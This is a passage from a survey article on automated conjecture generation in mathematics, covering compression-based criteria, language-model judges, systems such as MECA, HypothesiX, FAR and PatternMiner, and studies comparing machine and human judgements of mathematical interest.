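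For a conjecture generator, this would mean returning to whichever topic produced something most recently. AM did roughly that when it dropped exponentiation after finding no obvious properties. Mathematics has exceptions, such as Fermat's last theorem, which took more than 350 years to prove. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept such exceptions and say only that they are rare under their assumptions. They add that experience in a field can provide better assumptions, and that proofs might call for assumptions that favour deep objects.

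Their experiments support the general trends in three very simple computing systems, including a one-dimensional cellular automaton, but not in mathematics. The theory also measures effort in bits, and each additional bit can represent an increase in running time that no computer could provide. The theory gives a reason to consider recency, but a program would need its own data to decide how quickly to give up.

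### Ten criteria for a discovering agent

Barkeshli and colleagues give compression a smaller role. They list ten criteria for a program that discovers mathematics on its own. It should work in a language that can express new concepts, produce proofs that others can verify, and recognize when a theorem is new. It should propose and prove theorems, propose definitions, select a small number of its proposals as discoveries, and give reasons for its choices. Independent criteria should confirm those choices. The program should also be able to lay out a research programme and, when run in a loop, make new discoveries in every round.

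Compression appears as an example of a reason, since the program could rank each theorem by how much it shortens other proofs. A good compression score isn't enough, because independent confirmation, which may include evaluation by people, is also required. This requirement is sensible because the nested conjunctions, the digit of π and the statements about contradictions all score well on some formula, and a second test without that formula's weakness would expose them.

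### Compression for whom?

Researchers disagree about whether a program should follow human taste. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue against relying on it, although they accept that asking a language model what people would find worthwhile has worked in practice. They argue that people and machines differ in how they learn and what they already know, so a problem that teaches a person a great deal may teach a machine nothing. A language model also can't identify what it is about to understand, and in areas where no human has worked, it may be unable to tell a promising direction from a dead end.

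Some programs already explore mathematics from axioms alone, without human examples. Minimo does this, as does the agent in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026), which works in a Hilbert-style system of logic. After each generation of training, the agent selects useful theorems it has proved and turns each into a single action that it can use like an axiom in later proofs. Even "*A* implies *A*" typically takes five lines to prove in such systems, so reusing theorems quickly saves many steps. The number of theorems the agent discovered grew from one generation to the next, which is evidence that a program can build on its own results, though it doesn't show whether anyone would want them.

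Gangloff makes this objection in general terms. A standard defined by an agent's own history does not show what people would find worth pursuing, and an agent has to know that to produce anything of value to them. The risk is greater in mathematics than in laboratory science because a program with a poor standard can do a great deal of misdirected work before anyone checks it. Experiments in mathematics are cheap, fast and digital, as Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*.

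Aksenov and colleagues use only lengths and references in their scores, but they aim to keep programs close to human mathematics, and they calculate the scores with Mathlib's definitions, which people chose. In a library that a machine had written for itself, the same formulas would favour whatever the machine had already named. Barkeshli and colleagues compare the history of mathematics to evolution, in which natural laws limit what can happen but much of what does happen is due to chance. If they are right, a program that copied all human preferences would copy some that reflect the structure of mathematics and others that are habits.

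Much of the disagreement stems from the number of steps, *k*, in Bengio and Malkin's criterion. A reader who can follow ten steps at a time needs the theorem that 0 + *n* = *n* to see that 0 + 1000 = 1000, but a machine that can follow a thousand does not. The best library for the machine would therefore omit many results that people depend on, and might include others that are useful only in proofs too long for a person to follow. The human and machine libraries can differ in this way and still both be good compressions for their own readers.

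This suggests a compromise in which the program chooses freely but must compress for a reader with human limits. Bengio and Malkin note that people can hold only a few items in mind, and they propose testing whether a program benefits from a similar limit on how many earlier statements it may combine in one step. Such a limit would make each step easier for people to follow, but it would not exclude uninteresting results, since each of the nested conjunctions combines only two statements.

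## Language models that propose and judge research problems, 2025–2026

A program can calculate compression and proof length only for results it has already proved. Many recent conjecture generators avoid this limit by using a language model as the judge, since it can assess a statement before anyone has proved it. One model proposes a conjecture. Other models, or the same model with different instructions, search the literature for earlier versions, look for counterexamples and rate the conjecture's value. The first model then revises the conjecture, and the cycle repeats until the judges accept it or the budget runs out.

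The output often includes a written case for the conjecture. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), an agent starts from a seed paper and has to write a statement that an expert can understand without reading that paper. The agent also reports the searches it ran to check novelty, the examples it tested, what would follow if the conjecture were true, and the main obstacle to a proof. A mathematician therefore has several claims to check, instead of the number that HR gave its user. But language models can also write persuasively about weak ideas, so the value of the case depends on the checks behind it.

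### A stand-in for human interest

Language models have stood in for human judgments of interestingness since at least OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune presented in 2024. OMNI chose training tasks for agents in simulated worlds. An agent that picks tasks by how fast it is improving can waste time on trivial variants, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI gave a language model the tasks the agent could already do and had it predict which of the others people would find interesting. The agent then trained mainly on tasks that the model judged interesting and at which the agent was improving.

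Zhang and colleagues argued that learners tend to exploit any formula for interestingness, whereas a model trained on human writing has absorbed some of what people mean by "interesting". The argument is plausible for simulated worlds, where anyone can see that collecting a fourth piece of wood adds little. Judging mathematical statements is harder, because nobody knows whether they are true or what follows from them.

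Researchers have rarely tested language-model judges on their taste in research problems. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) notes that loops of proposal and critique also work in scientific modelling, but that researchers evaluate them by the quality of the resulting models, not by their taste in choosing problems.

### Discarding the easy and the false

LeanConjecturer, which Onda and colleagues built in 2025, selects conjectures without rating how interesting they are. According to Das's *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), the system extracts information from a Mathlib file and prompts a language model to write new theorem statements in Lean. It discards statements that are not valid Lean or that a general-purpose tactic such as aesop can prove. From 40 files, it generated over 12,000 candidates in topology and set theory, of which about 3,700 passed.

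Passing the test means only that a simple tactic failed to prove the conjecture. Such a tactic probably couldn't prove from scratch that the square root of 1,000,003 is irrational, but that doesn't make the statement a worthwhile theorem. Das similarly argues that conjectures from LeanConjecturer and related systems often reduce immediately to known problems.

Filtering by counterexample removes far more. Das describes a system by Chuharski and colleagues in which GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote conjectures about soluble groups, which are groups built up from commutative pieces. The models also wrote code to test each conjecture in GAP, a program for computing with groups, and received any counterexamples as feedback. They produced 792 conjectures, about 420 of them distinct. Only 40 survived testing, about 5 percent of the original 792, and that was before anyone considered whether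 they were interesting. A few conjectures were already in the literature.

### MECA: a proof with a gap

*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for partly proved conjectures. The system develops each conjecture together with "mechanisms", which are arguments that establish a definite step towards proving or refuting it. It records what each mechanism requires, what it proves, and what is still missing.

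One of their examples compares two versions of a step in an optimization algorithm. Each version uses a different function to measure distance, and the curvatures of the two functions differ by at most *ε*. If the first function has curvature at least *μ* throughout a region *R*, a short argument shows that the distance between the two end points is at most *ε*/*μ* times the length of the second step. With *ε* = 0.1, *μ* = 2 and a second step of length 1, the distance is at most 0.05. The argument works only if both end points lie in *R*, so MECA records this condition as the gap. A second mechanism might fill the gap by showing that a small enough step cannot leave *R*.

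An explorer agent proposes mechanisms and revises the conjecture, while critic agents check the arguments and the statement. The explorer can't make the problem easy by changing its subject or adding assumptions, because MECA fixes the permitted ones at the start. An earlier review rejects restatements, direct corollaries and superficial changes to a parameter. A judge then examines how far the accepted arguments go:

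- If they establish no substantial part of a proof or refutation, the conjecture goes back to the explorer.
- If they establish a substantial part and leave one to three precise gaps, it goes to a final critic.
- If they seem to settle the whole question, MECA sets the conjecture aside for verification, since it may no longer be open.

This resembles STP's rule that a conjecture should be barely provable, but MECA examines the content of a partial argument, while STP counts successful proof attempts. The partial argument also shows a mathematician where to start. But MECA's rule favours problems close to existing methods. Goldbach's conjecture would probably have failed it in 1742, when nobody could prove any substantial part of the conjecture.

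Long and colleagues used MECA to construct 100 problems from the literature and from broad open questions. Automated provers then tried to prove and refute each one, and the researchers report that the problems remained challenging. This test measures difficulty, so it can't show whether mathematicians want the answers. Long and colleagues also say that the critics' approval doesn't certify a conjecture as true or even open.

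*Moonshine* (2026) describes an agent that works in a similar way. It forms a conjecture from some structure it has found, connects it with existing theory, and looks for proofs and counterexamples that show when it holds. The paper's main example is the Neural Jacobian Conjecture. The classical Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume, is a nonzero constant. Moonshine formulated an analogue for a class of neural networks and did not try to settle the classical conjecture.

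The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) points out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models have since disproved the classical conjecture, one of several famous problems they have settled with counterexamples. This doesn't settle the neural version, which concerns different maps, but it shows the risk of reasoning by analogy. A new conjecture can be appealing because it resembles a famous one, even if the evidence for the famous one doesn't support it.

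### Guessing what a paper proves

Another approach compares generated conjectures with theorems that mathematicians chose to publish. *COMPOSE* (2026) describes a system that generates claims from citations and the formal structure of earlier theorems, then uses text retrieval and language-model judges to score them against the main claims of later papers. No proof assistant checks the claims, and the program that picks out each paper's main claim can make mistakes. Text similarity is also unreliable. In several examples, a competing method's claim was closer to the target in wording but missed the theorem.

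LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026), in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, examined what information a model needs to guess a theorem. They took 61 main theorems from 12 papers, removed each theorem and its proof, and divided the remaining setup into six parts, such as definitions, objects and conditions. For each theorem, DeepSeek-V4-Pro then wrote one conjecture from the full setup, one with each part left out in turn, and one from each part alone, for a total of 793 conjectures.

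A language-model judge gave conjectures generated with the full setup an average of 0.93 out of 1 for quality but only 0.61 for agreement with the paper's hidden theorem. Removing one part of the setup made little difference, while keeping only the most informative part, the mathematical objects, lowered agreement to 0.46. In the only expert check, the judge agreed moderately with one mathematician on 15 conjectures from a separate set.

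Some of these guesses are easier than they sound. One paper defines a reduced Gröbner basis of one algebraic structure relative to another and proves that it is unique. A Gröbner basis is a convenient set of generators for calculations with polynomials, and the ordinary reduced version always exists and is unique. Anyone who knew this would guess that the relative version is unique too, as the model did. LaHue and colleagues also found that in 12 of the 61 cases, the theorem was nearly revealed by a list of possible generalizations that the model had written as part of the setup.

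Agreement with published theorems is at least based on choices mathematicians made for their own reasons. But when used to steer a program, it favours the obvious next step and, like FERMAT's fixed list of targets, undervalues original ideas.

### HypothesiX and the Birch test

The number theorist Bryan Birch proposed a stricter standard, which Yang-Hui He and Mikhail Burtsev later formalized. Under the Birch test, an AI system must make a discovery without human intervention, and the discovery must reveal a concrete mathematical structure and be important enough to start new research.

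Das applied the test to HypothesiX, an agent that adds a reasoning layer to OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent generated 78 conjectures about the distribution of primes. In the main example, Das asked for a "simple yet non-trivial" inequality between the number of primes up to *x* and the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). This request specified the kind of statement and the two quantities to compare, which is about as much as a user of Graffiti had to supply. Das nevertheless argues that the request gave only a general topic, so the discovery counts as automatic.

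HypothesiX responded by defining a new function, *B*_Q(*x*). Let *Q* be a product of different primes that include 2 and 3. The primes up to *x* are grouped by their remainder on division by *Q*. For each remainder *r* such that neither *r* nor *r* + 2 shares a factor with *Q*, one group has remainder *r* and another has the same remainder as *r* + 2. *B*_Q(*x*) is the sum, over all such *r*, of the size of the smaller group. For *Q* = 6, the only suitable *r* is 5, and *r* + 2 = 7 leaves remainder 1. Up to 30, five primes leave remainder 5 (5, 11, 17, 23 and 29) and three leave remainder 1 (7, 13 and 19), so *B*₆(30) = 3.

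The agent conjectured that for every such *Q* and every *x* ≥ 7, the number of twin prime pairs is at most *B*_Q(*x*) + 2. Das checked this for *Q* = 30 and *Q* = 210 up to a million, and writes that current methods can't prove it.

The two tested cases have a short proof if one counts the pairs with both members at most *x*. When neither member of a pair divides *Q*, one prime has some remainder *r* and the other has remainder *r* + 2, so there are at most *B*_Q(*x*) such pairs. For *Q* = 30 and *Q* = 210, the only other pairs are (3, 5) and (5, 7), and the extra 2 accounts for them.

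The conjecture is false for general *Q*. Take *Q* = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 and *x* = 13. There are three twin prime pairs up to 13, but the conjecture allows at most two because *B*_Q(13) = 0. This value is 0 because 13 is the only prime up to 13 that doesn't divide *Q*, and its neighbours 11 and 15 both share a factor with *Q*. Das's numerical test stopped just before 2,310, the first product of consecutive primes for which the conjecture fails.

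The function may still be worth studying. Das proves some of its other properties and connects it with sieve theory, the standard set of methods for counting primes. It will satisfy Birch's third condition if other people use it.

Das also proposes a score for non-triviality. An embedding model turns the text of known conjectures into points, and the score of a new conjecture depends on its Mahalanobis distance from them. This distance is scaled by how widely the known points spread in each direction, so being 2 units from the centre where they typically vary by 1 counts the same as being 20 units away where they vary by 10. One concern is that text embeddings mostly capture subject and wording. For example, the inequality for *Q* = 30 is easy and the claim that it holds for every *Q* is false, but the two statements differ by only a few words and would probably get similar scores.

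### 665 problems in differential geometry

In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) build an agent from a generator and an evaluator, both using OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Their prompts describe a good problem as one that shows deep insight, connects different fields and is extremely simple to state, and give the Riemann hypothesis, the Atiyah–Singer index theorem and the Poincaré conjecture as examples.

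The generator has to write a research problem with no known answer and explain why the problem is good. The evaluator checks the problem's logic, level and novelty, and whether the explanation is convincing. It sends criticisms back to the generator until it has none left. Neither prompt includes a literature search, so the novelty check seems to depend on what the model learned in training.

Chen and Jiang ran the agent on 200 topics in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces, with five problems per topic. This should have given 1,000 problems, but they report 665 without explaining the difference. They write that human verification found that many of the problems were unknown to experts and had unique research value. They don't say how many, who checked them, or what the checkers had to do.

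The paper prints two of the problems, both about exotic spheres. An exotic sphere can be deformed continuously into an ordinary sphere, but not smoothly. Work from 1974 answers the central question of each problem, although Chen and Jiang write that, as far as they know, nobody has studied either one.

The first problem is whether an exotic sphere can be the soul of a space and, if so, how many extra dimensions the space must have. Every complete space without negative curvature has a soul, a compact core that determines the space's overall shape. In 1974, Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer constructed a seven-dimensional exotic sphere with no negative curvature. Combining it with a straight line, as one combines a circle with a line to get a cylinder, gives an eight-dimensional space with that sphere as its soul, so one extra dimension is enough.

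The problem also asks for an example that is twisted like a Möbius strip, and the same construction provides one. Gromoll and Meyer's sphere is a quotient of the group Sp(2) by an action of Sp(1), and the corresponding quotient of Sp(2) × ℝ⁴ is a twisted space with four extra dimensions. The remaining question of which exotic spheres and numbers of dimensions are possible is a reasonable one for research.

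The second problem is whether the collection of all ways to give a sphere nonnegative curvature can differ in shape between an exotic sphere and the ordinary one. It can, because Nigel Hitchin proved in 1974 that some nine-dimensional exotic spheres cannot have positive scalar curvature, an average of the curvature in all directions. It follows that they can't have nonnegative curvature in every direction, so the collection is empty for these spheres but not for the ordinary one. The more detailed questions that follow, about how many separate pieces the collection has, are better.

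These are the examples Chen and Jiang chose to print, so they cast doubt on the verification of the rest. They also suggest a weakness in the evaluator's instructions. In its explanation of the first problem, the generator describes the problem as "simple to state, deeply open" and as lying where several fields meet, closely matching the qualities listed in the prompt. An evaluator that looks for these qualities in the explanation may reward the generator for claiming them.

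Chen and Jiang conclude that the problems are "not so exciting" and that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture. They suggest better prompts and narrower topics. A literature search would probably help more with novelty, and it would give the evaluator information that the generator did not have.

### FAR: selecting from human problems

FAR, a system for combinatorics, takes its problems from mathematicians. It scans papers for conjectures, tries to solve them, and selects the results that people should read. Techno-Science gives the numbers for one trial:

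| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers scanned | 51,110 |
| Papers in the chosen field | 5,245 |
| Conjectures and possible open problems extracted | 6,453 |
| Problems kept after a check of their status | 4,717 |
| Answers presented as new | 1,050 |
| Answers accepted by checking agents | 598 |
| Results considered interesting enough for mathematicians | 77 |

The last step rejected 87 percent of the answers that the checking agents had accepted. Every answer addressed a question that some mathematician had thought worth writing down, so FAR had to pick out the better results from material that people had already filtered. This is easier than recognizing a good question among thousands that a machine invented.

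FAR's developers examined 15 results they considered particularly interesting. All 15 were correct, but someone had obtained one of them a few months earlier, and the automated searches had missed it. This is encouraging evidence about correctness but weaker evidence about selection, because the developers picked the 15 themselves and did not compare them with the 521 rejected answers. Examining a sample of the rejected answers would show whether the filter was discarding good mathematics.

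In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from recent papers and used GPT-5 Mini to estimate how interesting each one was. They then gave a random sample of 200 to stronger GPT models, which proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A further review by a model accepted 84 percent of these, but no experts checked them.

The models classified roughly 60 percent of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds of attempts as off-the-shelf, meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list. One was the trivial group, which has a single element. Several seemed to work because the mathematician had left out an assumption, and some responses included a suggested repair to the conjecture. A generator that deletes every refuted conjecture could therefore lose a good idea because of careless wording. MECA's practice of sending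 a faulty statement back for revision seems better.

### PatternMiner: from small models to readable conjectures

The generators described so far produce conjectures mainly by reasoning about text. *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also learns from examples. A person supplies a broad objective, such as finding out when a certain family of numbers is zero. A language-model agent turns this into a prediction task, calculates examples with mathematical software, and trains a small model on them, such as a decision tree or a neural network. The agent then studies what the model relies on and expresses it as a conjecture. It searches for counterexamples and can use any it finds to revise the conjecture or train another model.

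One task concerned Kronecker coefficients. A partition of *n* is a way of writing *n* as a sum, such as 10 = 7 + 2 + 1. Each partition corresponds to a basic type of symmetry, and the Kronecker coefficient of three partitions counts how often one type occurs in the product of the other two. The agent trained a collection of decision trees to predict when this coefficient is zero and found that their predictions depended mainly on the largest part of each partition.

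This led to a rule that a person can apply by hand. The first step is to subtract the largest part of each partition from *n*. If one of the three results is greater than the sum of the other two, the coefficient is zero. For example, partitions of 10 with largest parts 9, 9 and 7 give 1, 1 and 3, so the coefficient is zero because 3 is greater than 1 + 1. Mathematicians already knew this rule as Murnaghan's condition. The agent also tried a similar rule for the two largest parts, but counterexamples refuted it.

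Neural networks are harder to read because their internal quantities have no names. The agent looks for inputs that produce similar activity in the same part of the network, guesses what property they share, and tests whether the activity predicts that property on new data. It repeats the test on the raw data and on an untrained network to check whether the signal depends on what the network learned.

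Such controls are necessary. In one test, the agent used a sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to extract meaningful features from a network. Its features gave an AUROC of 0.9854, while random combinations of the same internal quantities gave 0.9855, so the autoencoder added nothing. The agent also trained a classifier whose answer depended on the order of two permutations, although the correct answer does not. However, Zeng and colleagues found in a controlled comparison that intervening on a model's internal parts led to rules that generalized better.

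PatternMiner was tested on five problems from Richard Stanley's survey of positivity problems in algebraic combinatorics, over 205 research sessions. It proved new results on four of them but only rediscovered known results on the fifth, which concerned Kronecker coefficients. One new inequality settled two conjectures published by other mathematicians. Another result, which restricted how a conjecture about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials could fail, lost much of its importance when OpenAI resolved the whole conjecture.

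The agent's work on Stanley's problem about Schubert structure constants, which count geometric configurations, revealed the most about its mathematical taste. A known type of test can show that one of these numbers is zero by looking at only some of the dimensions involved. The agent found cases that needed five dimensions, then looked for cases that needed six, then seven. The researchers had to redirect it towards a construction for every size, which led to a theorem that no fixed number of dimensions is enough. The agent had been collecting harder examples instead of pursuing the general question, which most mathematicians would find more interesting.

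Interpretation matters most when a machine forms its own concepts. A network that predicts which coefficients are zero has learned something valuable, but a mathematician can't use it in a proof or judge whether it is interesting until someone can state what it is. Aggarwal and colleagues remark that interest is especially hard to recognize in new ideas, and it is harder still when an idea exists only as numerical weights. PatternMiner offers a way to turn weights into statements, but its clearest successes recovered quantities that mathematicians already used, such as the largest part of a partition. The agent could recognize these because they have names. A concept that nobody has named would be a much harder test, and it is the case that matters for a program exploring on its own.

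### What people said about machine taste

The achievements that attracted the most attention in 2026 were solutions to problems that people had posed. OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major problems, and Gowers, writing a few days later in August, singled out two of them as among the most important in their fields. He still doubted that language models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because if they were, they would have produced a flood of results, given their speed. He was asking what kinds of problems they are good at solving, not whether they choose good ones.

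His argument from the lack of a flood soon became outdated, as he had expected. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI announced 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. The company said that a single agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt. This shows how far AI had advanced at solving problems, but the problems had mostly been selected already, since they came from the existing list of open problems.

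The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* summarizes a talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in which Tao warned that results might arrive faster than people could review them. He argued that mathematicians would have to spend more effort on explaining proofs and fitting them into broader theories. Zeng and colleagues conclude instead that good conjectures will become scarce once proofs are plentiful.

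On 23 October, a Mathstodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), quoted an essay claiming that the leading laboratories were trying to establish that their newest systems showed early signs of "research taste". The essay predicted that OpenAI would run an internal model called Bel on one problem from a mathematician's area, and would then report that it had found and exhausted all the related problems in that person's research programme.

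Such a demonstration would be impressive, but it would test thoroughness more than taste. The mathematician would have chosen the area and the first problem, and a model that solves every related problem does not have to pick out the important ones. A better test would limit the model to three problems and compare its choices with those the mathematician made in advance.

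## How well the measures match mathematicians' own choices, 2025–2026

Most designers of conjecture generators have assumed that their scores resemble human judgement. Researchers have recently begun to test this by asking people to rate problems and theorems, and by studying which results mathematicians highlight in libraries and papers.

### Ratings of competition problems

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language models with two groups of people. The larger group was 63 online participants with some college mathematics. Each participant spent at least a minute on each of ten problems, then rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. The problems came from a set of 18: eight from American school contests, a rewritten version of each, and two controls. One control was "What is 28 + 13?", and the researchers excluded anyone who rated its interest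 above 90. The other group was 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, who rated past olympiad problems and gave their reasons.

For the contest problems, the researchers calculated R², the share of the variation in people's average ratings that a model's average ratings account for. For ratings of interest, R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 across models. When the researchers repeatedly split the human participants into random halves, R² between the halves averaged 0.72, so the best models seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another.

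This comparison makes the models look better than they are. The researchers compared each model with the whole human sample, whose average is steadier than that of either half. With the usual correction for this, a perfect judge would reach an R² of about 0.92, not 0.72. The easy control, 28 + 13, also raises every model's score. Suppose the average ratings of the other 17 problems vary around 60 with a standard deviation of 8, while the control gets 10. A judge that couldn't tell the real problems apart, and gave them all the same higher score and the control a low one, would still reach an R² of 0.68.

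Averages can also hide disagreement. If three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80 and a model rates it 50 three times, the averages match, but the model's ratings would have to move by an average of 20 points to match the people's. Those 20 points are the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of ratings. The distance averaged 9.5 between halves of the human sample, 12.4 for the closest model, Mistral 7B, and between 15.6 and 21.9 for the other eleven models. Most models gave a much narrower range of ratings than people did.

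Mistral 7B's result is probably partly due to chance. When the researchers lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, its distance rose to 19.0. Random answers can reproduce the spread of human ratings without representing anyone's taste. Pooling the ratings of three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3 reduced the distance to 9.1, about the same as the distance between halves of the human sample. A generator guided by a single judge may discard statements that only a minority of mathematicians would love, while a varied panel could keep some of them.

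The models' reasons for finding mathematics interesting also matched the olympiad competitors' reasons only weakly. The competitors rated how much various criteria mattered to them, such as whether the statement is simple and elegant. For each criterion, their answers covered the whole range from "not important" to "very important". When the researchers asked each model the same questions 50 times, most models gave only one or two different answers per criterion.

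### Interest and difficulty

Mishra and colleagues also measured how closely each rater linked interest with difficulty. R² between the two averaged 0.47 for people and about 0.9 for reasoning models, including 0.86 for GPT-5 and 0.96 for o3. Difficulty therefore accounted for about half of the variation in interest for a typical person and nearly all of it for o3.

Difficulty is therefore a reasonable proxy for interest, but it captures only about half of it. Asking a reasoning model to rate interest may not capture the rest, because its ratings are nearly the same as difficulty ratings. If a generator already uses the pass rate, the model's ratings may add little information about interest, though the model can still catch badly formed statements.

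The true gap between people and models is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The human figure comes from one person's single ratings of ten problems, while the models' figures seem to use averages over many responses, which removes noise that would lower R². People also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32 between participants, and Mistral 7B was as low as 0.41.

The competitors' reasons also suggest that difficulty isn't the main attraction. When they explained why a problem interested them, the reasons they chose most often were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution, all of which both easy and hard problems can have.

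The researchers also suggest the length of a model's reasoning as a possible proxy for interest. Four reasoning models wrote more before rating a contest problem as interesting than before rating one as dull. But they also wrote more before rating a problem as difficult, so length may just reflect difficulty. On the olympiad problems, length was no longer linked to interest.

### Problems that models wrote

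A conjecture generator needs a measure of interestingness that works on machine-made statements. To test such statements, Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 contest problems, removed the invalid ones by hand, and collected 360 ratings from 30 new participants, who didn't know where the problems came from. The three models' problems received similar average ratings, from 59.4 to 62.8. Mistral 7B wrote no better problems than o3, even though its own ratings had been the closest to people's and o3's the furthest away.

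The models were much worse at judging these problems. The best correlation with human ratings was 0.34 (R² = 0.11), which could be due to chance. The judges that did best on the human-written problems did not do best here. Part of the drop may come from the problems themselves, because none had an average rating below 43.5, so there was no clearly uninteresting problem like 28 + 13 to raise the correlation. But a generator's output may well be similar, with many passable candidates and few clearly uninteresting ones.

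The human ratings are also flawed. One of the highest-rated problems, with an average of 75.3, gives four equations and asks for the remainder when *d* is divided by *i*. As printed, the equations give *i* = 3 and *d* = 11.4, so there is no ordinary remainder. The problem passed the researchers' validity check, and participants apparently found it interesting without solving it.

### Asking experts about geometry

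In *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024) propose asking experts instead. They start from Larry Wos's 1980s question of what properties would allow a reasoning program to find new and interesting theorems. Existing programs filter theorems by measures such as the number of symbols, the number of derivation steps, and the contribution to later theorems. Quaresma and colleagues point out that nobody had validated these filters.

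The researchers planned three surveys. In the first, experts describe an occasion when they called a geometry theorem interesting. They then list at least five interesting theorems and five uninteresting ones, using at least five adjectives to explain each choice. The researchers turn these answers into a weighted list of characteristics. In the second survey, different experts decide whether theorems from the first are interesting and rate how far each characteristic explains their decision. In the third, designers of theorem-finding programs suggest how to use the results.

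This design lets the experts supply the criteria, whereas the olympiad competitors rated criteria that the researchers had written. It also collects examples of uninteresting theorems, which are hard to find because people rarely publish them as such. However, the researchers count school teachers as experts along with university mathematicians, so some answers may describe what is interesting to teach.

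Quaresma and Graziani reported survey results in 2026 that, according to Gangloff, identified six dimensions of interest: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. A program can roughly estimate simplicity by counting symbols and usefulness by counting later uses. Aesthetic value has no obvious formula, and a theorem's history isn't recorded in its statement or proof. A program would also need a way to weigh the six against one another.

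The 2024 paper also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every theorem-producing program, whether it produces interesting theorems. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies to almost any question about what programs produce. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever prints "2 + 2 = 4", even though that statement is easy to recognize once it appears. The result leaves open whether a program can score individual theorems accurately.

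### Choices that mathematicians have already made

Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for what people show they want through their choices, as opposed to what they say in a survey. Gangloff applies this idea to 237,115 theorems that people wrote for Mathlib. He assumes that the more interesting a community finds a theorem, the more likely it is to single it out. He uses three labels:

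| Label | Who chose | What counts | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | authors of Mathlib files | the file's introduction lists it as a main result | 3,205 |
| Listed | curators | it is on one of four lists, such as Wiedijk's 100 theorems or an undergraduate syllabus | 414 |
| Named | the wider community | its description calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" | 1,684 |

The three labels rarely apply to the same theorems. The largest overlap is between listed and named theorems, which share only about a tenth of their combined total. A pattern that appears in all three is therefore unlikely to come from one group's habits.

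For each theorem, Gangloff calculates 15 ex-ante features, which are available as soon as the theorem is proved. They include the number of hypotheses, the proof/statement ratio, and the dependency height, which is the length of the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem. He converts each feature to a percentile within its subfield, so an algebra proof counts as long only if it is long for algebra. The score is a weighted sum of these percentiles. He uses logistic regression to find the weights that best separate the theorems people singled out from the rest, then tests them on files left out of the fitting.

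He measures success by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a theorem people singled out higher than one from the same subfield that they didn't. The table includes versions of several measures that earlier programs used.

| Score | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Proof/statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Spread of the proof over subfields | 0.636 | 0.651 | 0.657 |
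| Later usage | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Novelty compared with earlier results | 0.554 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| Surprise to a general language model | 0.491 | 0.298 | 0.295 |
| All ex-ante features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Ex-ante features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature does as well as the combination. Later usage is a weak predictor, and adding it to the features available beforehand changes the AUROC by at most 0.003. A program would therefore lose almost nothing by scoring a theorem immediately instead of waiting to see whether it gets used.

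Novelty and surprise match mathematicians' choices poorly. Novelty is a result's distance from the most similar earlier result, as measured by an embedding model, and it is close to chance at picking out listed and named theorems. Surprise is how improbable a statement is under a language model. In about 70 percent of pairs, the listed or named theorem is the less surprising one. The model may have seen many famous theorems in training, so this doesn't show that they were unsurprising when they were new. But a program that measured interest by this kind of surprise would still rank most of them low.

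Difficulty predicts mathematicians' choices only slightly better. Gangloff gave an automated prover 32 attempts at each of about 8,500 theorems. It succeeded at least once on 8.2 percent of the theorems people had singled out, 17.5 percent of similar ones they hadn't, and 38.1 percent of random ones. The theorems people choose are harder, but the AUROC is only 0.53 to 0.56, because the prover failed on most theorems and its results can't rank those by difficulty. A rule like STP's, which requires at least one successful attempt, would have discarded 92 percent of the theorems people had singled out. Such a rule may suit training this prover, but it would be a poor way to choose theorems for mathematicians to read.

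Even with the best AUROC, someone would still have to look through many unmarked theorems to find the marked ones, because only one in 74 is marked. If the scores of marked and unmarked theorems follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.783 means that about one in seven of the top-scoring 1 percent is marked. Adding the judge raises this to about one in six. The others may still be interesting, since a file's author may have left a good theorem unmarked.

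### What the weights favour

The fitted weights favour a theorem if its proof is long compared with its statement, rests on a deep chain of results and draws on several subfields. They also favour explicit hypotheses and some novelty, even though novelty alone predicts little. They count against statements that a general language model rates as improbable or that leave many details for Lean to infer. Gangloff warns that only the direction of each weight is reliable, because the fit can divide an effect among related features in different ways. Even the direction is unclear for closeness to the results used in the proof. His main text says that this closeness lowers the score, but the figures in his appendix imply that it raises it.

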